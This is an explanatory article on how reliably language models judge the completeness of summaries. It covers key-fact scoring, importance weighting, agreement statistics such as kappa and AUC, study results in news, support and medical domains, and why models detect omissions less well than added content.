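# Reliability of language models as judges of summary completeness

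## What grading a summary for completeness involves

Automatic summarization uses a computer to condense one or more texts into a shorter one that keeps the important content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarize news stories, meetings, medical consultations and old program code. Checking these summaries by hand requires reading the sources, which summaries are meant to make unnecessary, so a language model often checks them too. Researchers call a model prompted to grade a text a judge. The summarizer is the model or person that wrote the summary.

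Completeness, which some authors call coverage, is the degree to which a summary keeps the important content of its source. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything the summary says. A summary can become less complete while staying faithful, because deleting a true sentence doesn't make the remaining ones false. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of omission in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They collected a model's answers to 6,733 questions, then had the model delete the most important piece of information from each answer. For questions with a single right answer, reference documents supported 82.6% of claims before the deletion and 82.8% after it. One trimmed answer, to a question about which tribe Geronimo led, describes his campaigns at some length without mentioning the Apache. The study tested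 answers rather than summaries, but a faithfulness check would also fail to detect that a summary had left out the decisive fact.

### Key facts and the scores built on them

Scoring completeness requires deciding what the summary should have kept. The usual unit is the key fact, a short statement of one piece of source content that a good summary should keep. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) limits a key fact to a single piece of information with at most two or three entities, such as "Kevin Carr set off on his journey from Dartmoor." An omission is a key fact that the summary leaves out. *OmitEHR* (2026), which covers hospital records, identifies omissions by judging whether a sentence in the record belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there. Most of what a summary drops does not belong in it, so its absence is not an omission.

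Which facts are key depends on the reader's purpose. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of summaries in six domains, uses separate categories of key facts for each domain, such as decisions and proposals for a meeting, price and time for a booking, and research findings for a medical paper. Which facts are key can also depend on circumstances within a domain. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce, a detail the summary should leave out unless the doctor suspects a Listeria infection. People and models often disagree about such choices, and this disagreement affects every score below.

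FineSurE's scoring scheme, which later work has built on, uses two prompts. In the first, the model receives the source and the summary and sorts each summary sentence into one of nine categories: seven types of factual error, "other error" and "no error". In the second, it receives the summary and a list of key facts, judges whether a reader could infer each fact from the summary, and lists the sentences that support it. Three fractions are then calculated from the results.

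Faithfulness = summary sentences without a factual error ÷ all summary sentences

Completeness = key facts conveyed ÷ key facts listed

Conciseness = summary sentences that convey at least one key fact ÷ all summary sentences

In the paper's example, a three-sentence summary is checked against a list of four key facts. One of the sentences is factually correct (33%), the summary conveys three of the four key facts (75% for completeness), and two of the three sentences contain those facts (66% for conciseness). Conciseness here measures how many of the summary's sentences are relevant, not its length, so a rambling sentence with one key fact counts in full.

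Graders need a rule for content that a summary covers only partly. If the source says a patient has severe pain and the summary says "pain", Schumacher and colleagues count an omission. OmitEHR instead uses three levels, marking content as directly stated, indirectly reflected or absent. Two studies can therefore give the same summary different completeness scores even if their graders agree on what it says.

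The plain fraction also weights all key facts equally. The importance-weighted form gives each fact its own weight and divides the total weight of the facts the summary conveys by the total weight of all the facts listed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the same ratio for grading any answer against a list of criteria, but also allow negative weights for things an answer should not contain.

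### An invented example

Suppose an analyst receives a summary of intelligence reports. The reports contain ten key facts. Nine are ordinary, such as fuel deliveries, troop rotations and a change of commander. The tenth, which is critical, is that a unit near the border has orders to cross it on Friday. Summary A keeps eight of the ordinary facts, while Summary B keeps five of them and the critical one. Neither summary contains a false statement.

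| Weight of the critical fact (ordinary facts weigh 1) | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 2 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| 5 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Only the critical fact counts | 0/1 = 0.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

With equal weights, A looks clearly better, although its reader will be surprised on Friday. The two summaries tie at a weight of 3, and at a weight of 5 the ranking reverses. The result therefore depends on the choice of weight, which can't be determined from the reports alone.

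Published schemes differ on whether A or B is more complete. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), from a public evaluation of systems that answer questions using retrieved documents, includes a score that gives "vital" facts a weight of 1 and "okay" facts 0.5. This is the two-to-one ratio in the second row of the table, and A still scores higher. The follow-up work, *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), uses the share of vital facts as its main score, which puts B ahead. Schumacher and colleagues instead add up penalties for omissions, with 1 point for a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other. (A second component of their metric, for facts that point to a single diagnosis, does not apply here.) If the nine ordinary facts count as "other", B does better, with 0.4 penalty points to A's 1.1. If they count as "important", A does better, with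 1.5 to B's 2.0.

An older method bases the weights on which facts people include in their own summaries. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau gathered several human summaries of the same documents and weighted each fact by how many of them contained it. They then divided a summary's total weight by the highest total possible for the same number of facts. If five people had summarized the reports, and all five had included the border crossing while each ordinary fact appeared only once, A would score 8/12, or 0.67, and B would score 1.00. A summary containing only the border crossing would also score 1.00. The method measures how well a summarizer chose facts given how many it included, which is close to completeness but not the same.

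Wanner and colleagues tested whether weighting facts by importance makes a score more sensitive to the loss of important information. For questions with a single right answer, deleting the most important information lowered the score from 27.7% to 19.1% when all facts counted equally, and from 52.4% to 27.5% when only vital facts counted. For open-ended questions, where many facts could be considered vital, the vital-only score fell much less, from 40.9% to 29.9%. The researchers leave open how to assign weights more finely than vital or not vital.

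### Ways of asking the judge

Open scoring is the simplest method. The judge gets the source, the summary and a definition of completeness, and returns one score or verdict for the whole summary. To compare with their own scheme, Song and colleagues wrote such a prompt in the style of G-Eval, a widely used method in which the model follows written evaluation steps and then gives a rating. In their prompt, the judge identifies the main points of a news article, compares them with the summary and scores its completeness from 1 to 5. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) uses a similar prompt, in which the judge reads a chunk of COBOL, a programming language still common in old business systems, and assesses whether the summary accounts for all the significant logic.

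Open scoring takes little effort and needs no list of facts, but it hides how the judge arrived at the number. Song and colleagues give the example of a summary of a news report on a murder. Human annotators found eight of ten key facts in the summary, but the G-Eval judge gave it 2 out of 5. One example proves little about how often this happens, but a user who sees only the "2" can't tell whether the judge missed the eight facts or treated the other two as decisive.

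A judge can also compare. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging, which scores one text at a time, from pairwise judging, which picks the better of two, and listwise judging, which puts a whole set in order. Comparison helps when scores are coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to grade chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, separate scores produced a tie 59.8% of the time. When the same model saw both answers and had to say which was better, ties fell to 3.9%, and following its choices captured 61.2% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, up from 21.1%. (The pairs included 500 easy ones, which flatter both figures, and the grades were for general quality, not completeness.)

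The order in which two summaries are presented can sway a pairwise judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders, and calling a tie or asking a person if the preference flips. Even with this check, a judge may correctly prefer summary B to summary C when both lack the critical fact, so the preference does not show that B is complete.

Other methods break the question into smaller ones. A checklist judge answers a series of questions and combines the answers into a score. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written clinical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had one judge generate about 25 items from each consultation and answer them one at a time. Fact-by-fact checking has stricter rules about where the items come from. A model first lists the key facts of the source, preferably without seeing the summary,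 and the judge then decides whether the summary contains each one. This produces a completeness score and a list of the missing facts.

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a method halfway between these and open scoring. The judge sees the sources and the answer together and, in a single step, lists which facts the answer covers and which it misses. The score is again covered facts divided by covered plus missing facts. But because the judge compiles the list of facts while looking at the text it is grading, it may overlook a fact that the answer omits. That fact is then left out of the denominator, which raises the score.

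Smaller settings also affect a judge's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues varied whether the judge answered true or false or gave a rating from 0 to 10, whether it wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and whether it assessed the criteria one per call or all together. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique were more likely to say that an answer met a criterion, so they recognised more of the criteria that the answers met but caught fewer of those that the answers failed.

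Any of these methods can be used with or without a reference, which is usually a summary that a person wrote from the same source. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) argues that a good reference gives the judge a target for coverage and discourages it from rewarding wordiness. But human-written references can be inaccurate or incomplete. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts were the most common kind. A judge that relies on such a reference will not penalize a summary for omitting the same facts. A single reference also reflects only one person's choice of what to include. Nenkova and Passonneau looked at an official evaluation that scored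 each summary against one human summary, and found that some human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1. They concluded that stable scores needed at least five references, which few users of a summarizer will have.

### Measures of a judge's reliability

Most studies test a judge by comparing its output with human ratings or with errors the researchers planted. Their metrics measure different things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

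Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman and Kendall correlations use only their order. None of them shows whether a judge scores too generously. If people give three summaries 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a judge gives them 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the correlation is 1, but a user who set the pass mark at 0.6 would wrongly accept the third summary.

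The result also depends on what the study correlates. A summary-level correlation compares scores for individual summaries, and a system-level correlation compares the average scores of whole summarizers. Suppose people score one summarizer's three summaries 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another's 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while a judge gives the first set 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the second 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages match exactly, so the judge ranks the two summarizers correctly, and the correlation over all six summaries is 0.71, even though the judge reverses the order within each set. Landesberg found a milder case in real data, with the answers grouped by prompt. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had generally drawn good answers. The Great Nugget Recall reports a similar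 gap, with close agreement on the ranking of systems and much weaker agreement on individual questions. Weak agreement at that level is acceptable for a company choosing a summarizer, but not for an analyst who wants to know whether this morning's digest left something out.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree on categories such as "complete" and "incomplete", beyond the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 summaries complete, and they give the same verdict on 84. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Each rater called ten summaries incomplete, but they agreed on only two of them. Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that also handles more than two raters. Min and colleagues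 report an alpha of 0.79 for groups of three people deciding whether summaries conveyed given key facts, though those people saw a model's suggested answer each time, which may have increased their agreement.

AUC (area under the curve) suits a judge that gives scores when the researchers know which summaries are incomplete. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete summary below a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two incomplete summaries score 4 and 7, and three complete ones score 6, 8 and 9, the judge orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Fox and colleagues also use a paired variant, which compares each flawed note only with its own corrected version. They treat the result as an upper limit, because a working clinic doesn't have the corrected version.

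In daily use, a judge must either flag a summary or pass it. Its detection rate is the share of incomplete summaries it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of complete summaries it flags. Some papers report true-positive and true-negative rates instead. If "positive" means that a fact is present, as it would under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, the true-negative rate measures how well the judge catches missing facts. With the five scores above, flagging summaries that score 5 or below detects one of the two incomplete summaries and raises no false alarms. Raising the threshold to 7 detects both but also flags one of the three complete summaries. The AUC is the same at both thresholds because the judge's scores don't change.

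A detection rate therefore can't show a judge's skill without a false alarm rate, because a judge that flags every summary detects 100% of omissions. If 100 of 1,000 summaries have an omission, a judge with a 40% detection rate and a 30% false alarm rate flags 310 summaries, 270 of them wrongly. Its approval is also weak evidence that a summary is complete, since 60 of the 690 summaries it passes (8.7%) are incomplete, compared with 10% of all the summaries. A second judge with a 25% detection rate and a 3% false alarm rate finds fewer omissions, but it flags only 52 summaries, and nearly half of those flags are correct.

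Fox and colleagues found the same problem with real prompts. They gave a judge 156 medical texts that each contained one wrong statement and 144 that contained none. When they added an instruction to check for completeness as well, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. The new prompt caught 14 more of the bad texts and wrongly flagged 29 more of the good ones. The AUC was nearly the same for the two prompts (0.800 and 0.811), so the judge flagged more texts without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

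## How closely judges' completeness scores match human ratings

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its scores with human ratings of the same summaries. Song and colleagues did this for completeness in 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They used 2,500 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, produced by 25 summarization systems. Another research team had already listed the key facts for each article, and three annotators had marked which facts each summary contained. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66.

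The table compares several ways of scoring these summaries. The middle column gives the Pearson correlation with human completeness scores across individual summaries. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the human and automatic rankings of the 25 systems.

| Method | Single summaries | Ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a human-written summary) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
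| G-Eval, original version (a related score stands in for completeness) | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| G-Eval, reworded to ask for completeness | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| G-Eval, reworded and given the human key facts | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Fact by fact, with key facts listed by GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Fact by fact, with key facts listed by people | 0.69 | 0.95 |

On individual summaries, a count of the words shared with human-written summaries tracked the human scores better than GPT-4 did when it scored without a list of key facts. The word count had an advantage, because the annotators had drawn the key facts from those same human-written summaries. GPT-4 did much better when given the key facts. Its yes-or-no answers on individual facts matched the human labels at an alpha of 0.65, about as well as the annotators matched one another.

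The bottom row is an easier test than it looks because the human scores came from the same list of facts that the judge received. That judge only had to match facts to sentences, while the judge without a list also had to guess which facts people had chosen. Even in the row where GPT-4 listed the facts, it took them from a human-written summary rather than the article, so a person had already decided what mattered. The 0.30 row is closest to the situation of someone who has only the source and a model's summary.

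Results also depended heavily on the model. When judges were given human-written key facts, their correlation with human ratings on single summaries was 0.42 for Llama 2 70B, 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for Llama 3 70B. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Later work also found the effect of supplying a list of key facts.

### Six domains and two languages

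Min and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 on a broader benchmark, MSumBench. They took 25 English documents from each of six domains (news, government reports, medical literature, bookings, meetings and interviews) and translated all 150 into Chinese. Eight systems summarized the English versions and seven the Chinese ones, which gave 2,250 summaries. Crowd workers, three per item, labeled whether a summary conveyed a key fact, producing 188,800 labels. Agreement among the workers (alpha) averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.70 for news to 0.84 for government reports.

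Four models then served as judges. The table gives the correlation between their completeness scores and the human ones across single summaries.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Qwen came last in English and first in Chinese, so a judge that works well in one language needs to be tested again in another. The same models' scores matched human ratings less closely on faithfulness than on completeness, with faithfulness correlations from 0.41 to 0.67. Completeness here is the percentage of a fixed list of key facts that a summary includes, so the models didn't have to work out what might be missing. The higher correlations on completeness therefore don't show that the models find omissions more easily than errors.

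The wide range in summarizer quality probably raises these correlations. In English, the weakest summarizer (mT5, an older model) conveyed 4% of the key facts on average, and the strongest conveyed 55%. A judge gets credit for noticing that mT5's summaries are poor, even if it can't tell two decent summaries apart. Some judges also scored their own summaries higher or lower than other judges did, which is a separate source of error.

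The human labels may also be biased toward the models' answers, because the suggested answers that workers saw came from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four judges. Min and colleagues had two experts recheck faithfulness labels from an older dataset in which annotators saw a single model's opinion, and 95% of the wrong labels agreed with the model. They therefore showed workers arguments for both sides when collecting their own faithfulness labels, but kept the single suggestion for key facts because they considered that task simple. Llama did not match the human labels best in either language, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited from its own suggestions, but the workers might have agreed less with all four judges without them.

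People also found it easier to say whether a fact was in a summary than which facts should be on the list. GPT-4o proposed MSumBench's key facts, and a vote among three models filtered them. The two experts preferred these lists to the older dataset's 75% of the time, but the kappa for agreement between their choices was only 0.48.

A correlation of 0.7 between a judge and human raters is easier to interpret if we know how well the raters agree with each other. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports both figures for summaries of several videos at once. Three undergraduates scored coverage on 240 items, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.78. The judge's scores correlated with the students' average at 0.71. A fourth student who agreed with each of the others as well as they agreed among themselves would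 correlate with that average at about 0.83, because averaging three people's scores reduces random error. The researchers used the judge to study large numbers of summaries and advised caution about individual borderline cases.

### A judge that outscored human annotators

In one study, a GPT-4o judge came closer to an expert's verdicts than ordinary human annotators did. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Airbnb uses to summarize conversations between customers and support staff. For 522 cases, an expert auditor decided whether each summary covered the customer's issue, captured any promise of follow-up by the support agent, and was truthful. The GPT-4o judge answered the same yes-or-no questions, as did the annotators, who made three passes over each case and took the majority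 answer.

Wu and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall. The judge had the higher F1 on every question: 0.73 against 0.64 for the customer's issue, 0.47 against 0.33 for promises and 0.53 against 0.39 for truthfulness. It was also about 15 times faster. The published ratios imply the following counts for the two completeness questions, each with roughly 460 applicable cases.

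| Question and grader | Omissions in the audit | Omissions caught | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue, judge | 27 | 16 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Customer's issue, annotators | 27 | 17 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Agent's promise, judge | 12 | 7 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Agent's promise, annotators | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.66 |

(For a grader that only says yes or no, AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of complete summaries it passes.)

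The judge did slightly better than the annotators. On the customer's issue, it caught one fewer omission but did better overall because it raised far fewer false alarms. On promises, it caught three more omissions and raised three more false alarms. These numbers are so small that a few different verdicts would change the result. The judge also missed about four in ten omissions on both questions, so it was not a dependable check even though it did better than the annotators.

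A line in the prompt may have caused the judge to miss some incomplete summaries. It instructed the judge to answer "Yes", meaning complete, if the *summary* mentioned no promise or follow-up. Taken literally, this passes every summary that leaves out all the promises in a conversation. The guidelines for human annotators were sounder, with an option for cases where the *conversation* contained no promise. Airbnb's full completeness score also includes a third element, whether the summary captures the agent's solution, which the comparison with the auditor doesn't cover.

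### Near-chance results on medical answers

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found much weaker agreement. They tested judges on chatbot answers to patients' questions, not on summaries. An answer was incomplete if it lacked information that a patient needed to stay safe, and the judges had no source document to check answers against. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B (a version of Llama with extra medical training) and GPT-5 Mini. Each judge used a three-point scale and a five-point scale, both with and without worked examples, and a checklist.

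The answers came from two collections. In MedExpert, clinicians had read 540 answers, listed what each one omitted and rated the possible harm. They rated 34% of the answers as having an omission of at least moderate severity, which DeLucia and colleagues took as the cutoff for incomplete. The other collection was 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a large medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians for each question. GPT-4.1 checked the answers against those, and 77% counted as incomplete because they met fewer than 75% of the criteria.

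Excluding one setting, explained below, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale had the best result. OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

Worked examples made judges flag more answers but usually did not help them tell good answers from bad ones. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini's detection rate rose from 39% to 57%, while its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that examples only move the threshold for flagging an answer. Llama is a partial exception, since its detection rate on the same test rose from 4% to 47% and its AUC from 0.53 to 0.63.

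The study also used GPT-5 Mini to compare judges' and clinicians' explanations in 8,725 cases where both had called an answer incomplete. The comparison found the same core concern in 24.6% of cases, partial overlap in 45.2% and nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant user had asked about lifting weights. The clinician said the answer failed to warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's explanation cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Adding that advice would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

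The 24.6% figure has weaknesses too. GPT-5 Mini compared the explanations, guided by examples that two of the researchers had labeled, but it was also one of the judges. The standard was lenient in one respect, because a judge that included the clinician's complaint counted as fully aligned no matter how many others it listed. When judges and clinicians disagreed on the verdict, between 50% and 81% of the judges' false alarms, depending on the scoring method, were about gaps that clinicians thought inessential. For 49% to 77% of the omissions that judges missed, their explanations gave no sign that they had noticed the gap.

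DeLucia and colleagues excluded the checklist results on HealthBench, where AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. The reason is circularity. GPT-4.1 had produced the "clinician" verdicts by checking each answer against the clinicians' criteria and calculating the share it met. The checklist judges then checked the same answers against the same criteria and calculated the same share. A high AUC in this setting shows that different models mostly agree on whether an answer contains a named item. It can't show that a judge would notice a gap that a clinician would notice. (The paper says that this setting is also absent from the analysis of reasons, but the verdicts counted there total 27,135, and the remaining settings could have produced only 23,472. Some of the checklist verdicts may therefore be in the 24.6% figure.)

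### Did it help to name the required content?

The judges' AUCs were about 0.8 on support summaries and about 0.5 to 0.66 on medical summaries. One explanation is that the Airbnb support rubric specified what had to be present, while most of the medical judges had to work out for themselves what was missing.

Song and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the same GPT-4 judge and 1-to-5 scale, agreement with human scores rose from 0.30 to 0.55 when the prompt included the human key facts, although some of that gain arises because the human scores used the same list. The medical judges also agreed more with one another when they had a list. Their scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.77 when clinicians wrote the criteria, and at low to moderate levels in every other setting.

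MedExpert offers a more direct check because it had no ready-made criteria, so the judges had to write their own. For each question, the judge received two similar HealthBench questions with their clinician-written criteria, wrote a new list of about six items, and checked the answer against it. AUC was at about chance level for all three models (0.50 for Llama, 0.51 for OpenBioLLM and 0.50 for GPT-5 Mini), so breaking the judgment into yes-or-no questions didn't help by itself. The checklist also needed the right questions, and the models evidently didn't write them, since about 81% of the method's false alarms concerned gaps that clinicians considered inessential.

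The explanation is still incomplete. "The customer's issue" is only a category, so the GPT-4o judge had to find the actual issue, but it could do so because the conversation was in the prompt. The medical judges had only a question and an answer, so they needed medical knowledge and a sense of what could go wrong to notice the missing warning about dropped weights. The standard of comparison also differed, because Airbnb's auditor, annotators and judge all answered the same written questions, while MedExpert's clinicians decided for themselves what could harm a patient. The studies also used different judge models.

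These results support the narrower claim that judges are fairly good at checking a summary for specified content but poor at deciding what content a clinician would want. They don't show how much access to the source helps. Giving the MedExpert judges criteria written by clinicians would isolate the effect of having such criteria, and experiments that remove a known fact from a summary can show how a judge behaves when it has the source.

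### Why raw agreement misleads

On the question about agents' promises, Airbnb's judge and its annotators each agreed with the auditor 96.5% of the time. A grader that marked every summary complete would have agreed about 97.4% of the time, because only 12 summaries omitted a promise. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.45 for the judge, 0.32 for the annotators, and zero for that grader.

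In the largest study of this problem, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026 on three public benchmarks, none of which tests summaries. In each benchmark, the judge decides which of two answers is better. MT-Bench uses human preferences and allows ties, JudgeBench uses questions with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may understate what the newer models can do.

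On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of items, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. With kappa multiplied by 100, percent agreement exceeded it by an average of 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. The same percent agreement, such as 85%, can therefore reflect quite different levels of chance-corrected agreement on different tests.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap on MT-Bench between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) are about equally common, as they say, random verdicts would agree a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because they left human ties out of the percentages but seem to have included them in kappa. With ties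 counted, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement, so dropping the ties would account for roughly half of the gap and chance for the other half.

The correction for chance agreement depends on how common omissions are in the summaries a completeness judge grades. It is largest when nearly all the summaries are complete, or nearly all incomplete, because random verdicts then agree most often. Subtracting 35 or 40 points from every published agreement rate would therefore be a mistake. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites a correction of 33 to 41 points without mentioning that it applies to MT-Bench alone.

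The choice of human standard can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of statistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, mentions a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Another judge in the review had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Norman and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench, so success on one kind of judging is weak evidence of success on another. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, meaning that it almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair again, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Repeating a completeness check can therefore show that a judge is stable, but showing that its scores are right requires comparing them with an independent standard.

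### Ranking summarizers and grading one summary

In the first table, the original version of G-Eval correlated only weakly with human scores on single summaries (0.31), yet it ranked the 25 systems almost as people did (0.91). Averaging explains the difference. Suppose one summarizer's output is always 5 points more complete than another's, and the judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. Given one summary from each, the judge will score the better one higher about 57% of the time. Given 100 from each, the number per system in Song and colleagues' data, its average scores will put the two summarizers in the right order about 96% of the time.

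Many reassuring results are of this second kind. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), for instance, judges agreed with human raters that human-written summaries were more informative than those of five models. In *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), models write the list of facts used to grade long reports. These lists ranked systems in much the same order as human-written lists did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The same model judge matched facts to reports in both cases, so this result supports the automatic lists but does not test how well the judge matches facts.

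Averaging scores over many summaries reduces a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. If a judge tends to overlook missing dates, a summarizer that drops dates will rank too high however many summaries are averaged. Summarizers of similar quality are also harder to rank. Four of MSumBench's summarizers conveyed between 50% and 55% of the English key facts, while mT5 conveyed 4%. A judge that can tell those four from mT5 may still put them in the wrong order.

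Agreement also depends on the kind of score. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a public evaluation that received 76 sets of answers from competing systems. The organizers compared fully automatic scoring with a procedure in which people edited the lists of facts and checked the answers against them. *The Great Nugget Recall* had reported close agreement on rankings for this style of scoring. In the 2025 comparison, agreement was weakest for the strict score on vital facts, even though each system's result was an average over many questions. One likely reason is that this score uses fewer facts, so each disagreement about whether a fact is vital, or whether an answer contains it, changes the result more.

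## Why missing content is harder to detect than false content

Agreement rates count all of a judge's mistakes together, but omissions are harder to detect than false statements. Suppose the summary in the earlier example said that the unit near the border had orders to withdraw on Friday. The judge could find the passage about the unit's orders in the reports and see that it contradicts the summary. If the summary leaves the orders out, none of its sentences point to that passage. The judge has to pick out each fact in the reports, decide whether it matters and look for it in the summary.

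Checking a summary for omissions takes more work than checking it for false statements. Checking a five-sentence summary for false statements takes about five searches of the source. If the source contains 200 facts, checking the same summary for omissions takes 200 decisions about importance, plus a search of the summary for each fact that seems important. Some false statements are invented details, which the judge must confirm are absent from the source, but the judge knows which details to look for.

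*One note in three* (2026) reports that judges of AI-written clinical notes catch false content more reliably than missing content. Research outside summarization has tested parts of the explanation for this difference under simpler conditions.

### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about 10% of the lines in a document, gave a model both versions and asked it to list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A simple conventional program could do the task perfectly.

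The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were missing) and recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed). A model that copied out a whole poem would have perfect recall but 10% precision, for an F1 of about 18 out of 100. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2. It scored 95.4 on number sequences, 87.3 on poems and 30.9 on code, where no model scored above 40.

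Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three models, adding lines to the poems and code instead of deleting them.

| Model | Lines deleted, poems | Lines deleted, code | Lines added, poems | Lines added, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 35.7 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 31.3 | 99.5 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 29.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |

The difference averages 57 points, but the choice of added lines probably explains some of it. The lines came from Harry Potter material, and the prompt told the models so, so a model could spot them without comparing the two versions. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used less conspicuous additions, such as invented clauses in contracts and invented code in pull requests. The models it tested still found nearly all the added lines in code.

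Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they might miss the loss of one decisive fact. Part of this drop may come from how F1 is calculated, since the same number of false alarms lowers the score more when there are few real omissions to find.

### The explanation from attention

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that transformers (the design behind most current language models) use to relate parts of a text to one another. For each word or word fragment, the model computes a query, compares it with the keys of other words, and draws information mainly from the words whose keys match best. A query can match the keys of an added line, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the edited document, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap.

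When a line is deleted from a document, a model given both versions can still find the line in the original, but it has to detect that the edited version contains no match. Standard attention weights always add up to 1, so a failed search returns a blend of other words instead of a clear sign that nothing matched.

Fu and colleagues tested their idea by putting a marker in place of each deleted line. When the marker was the words "missing line" in angle brackets, average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of ten underscores raised scores somewhat less.

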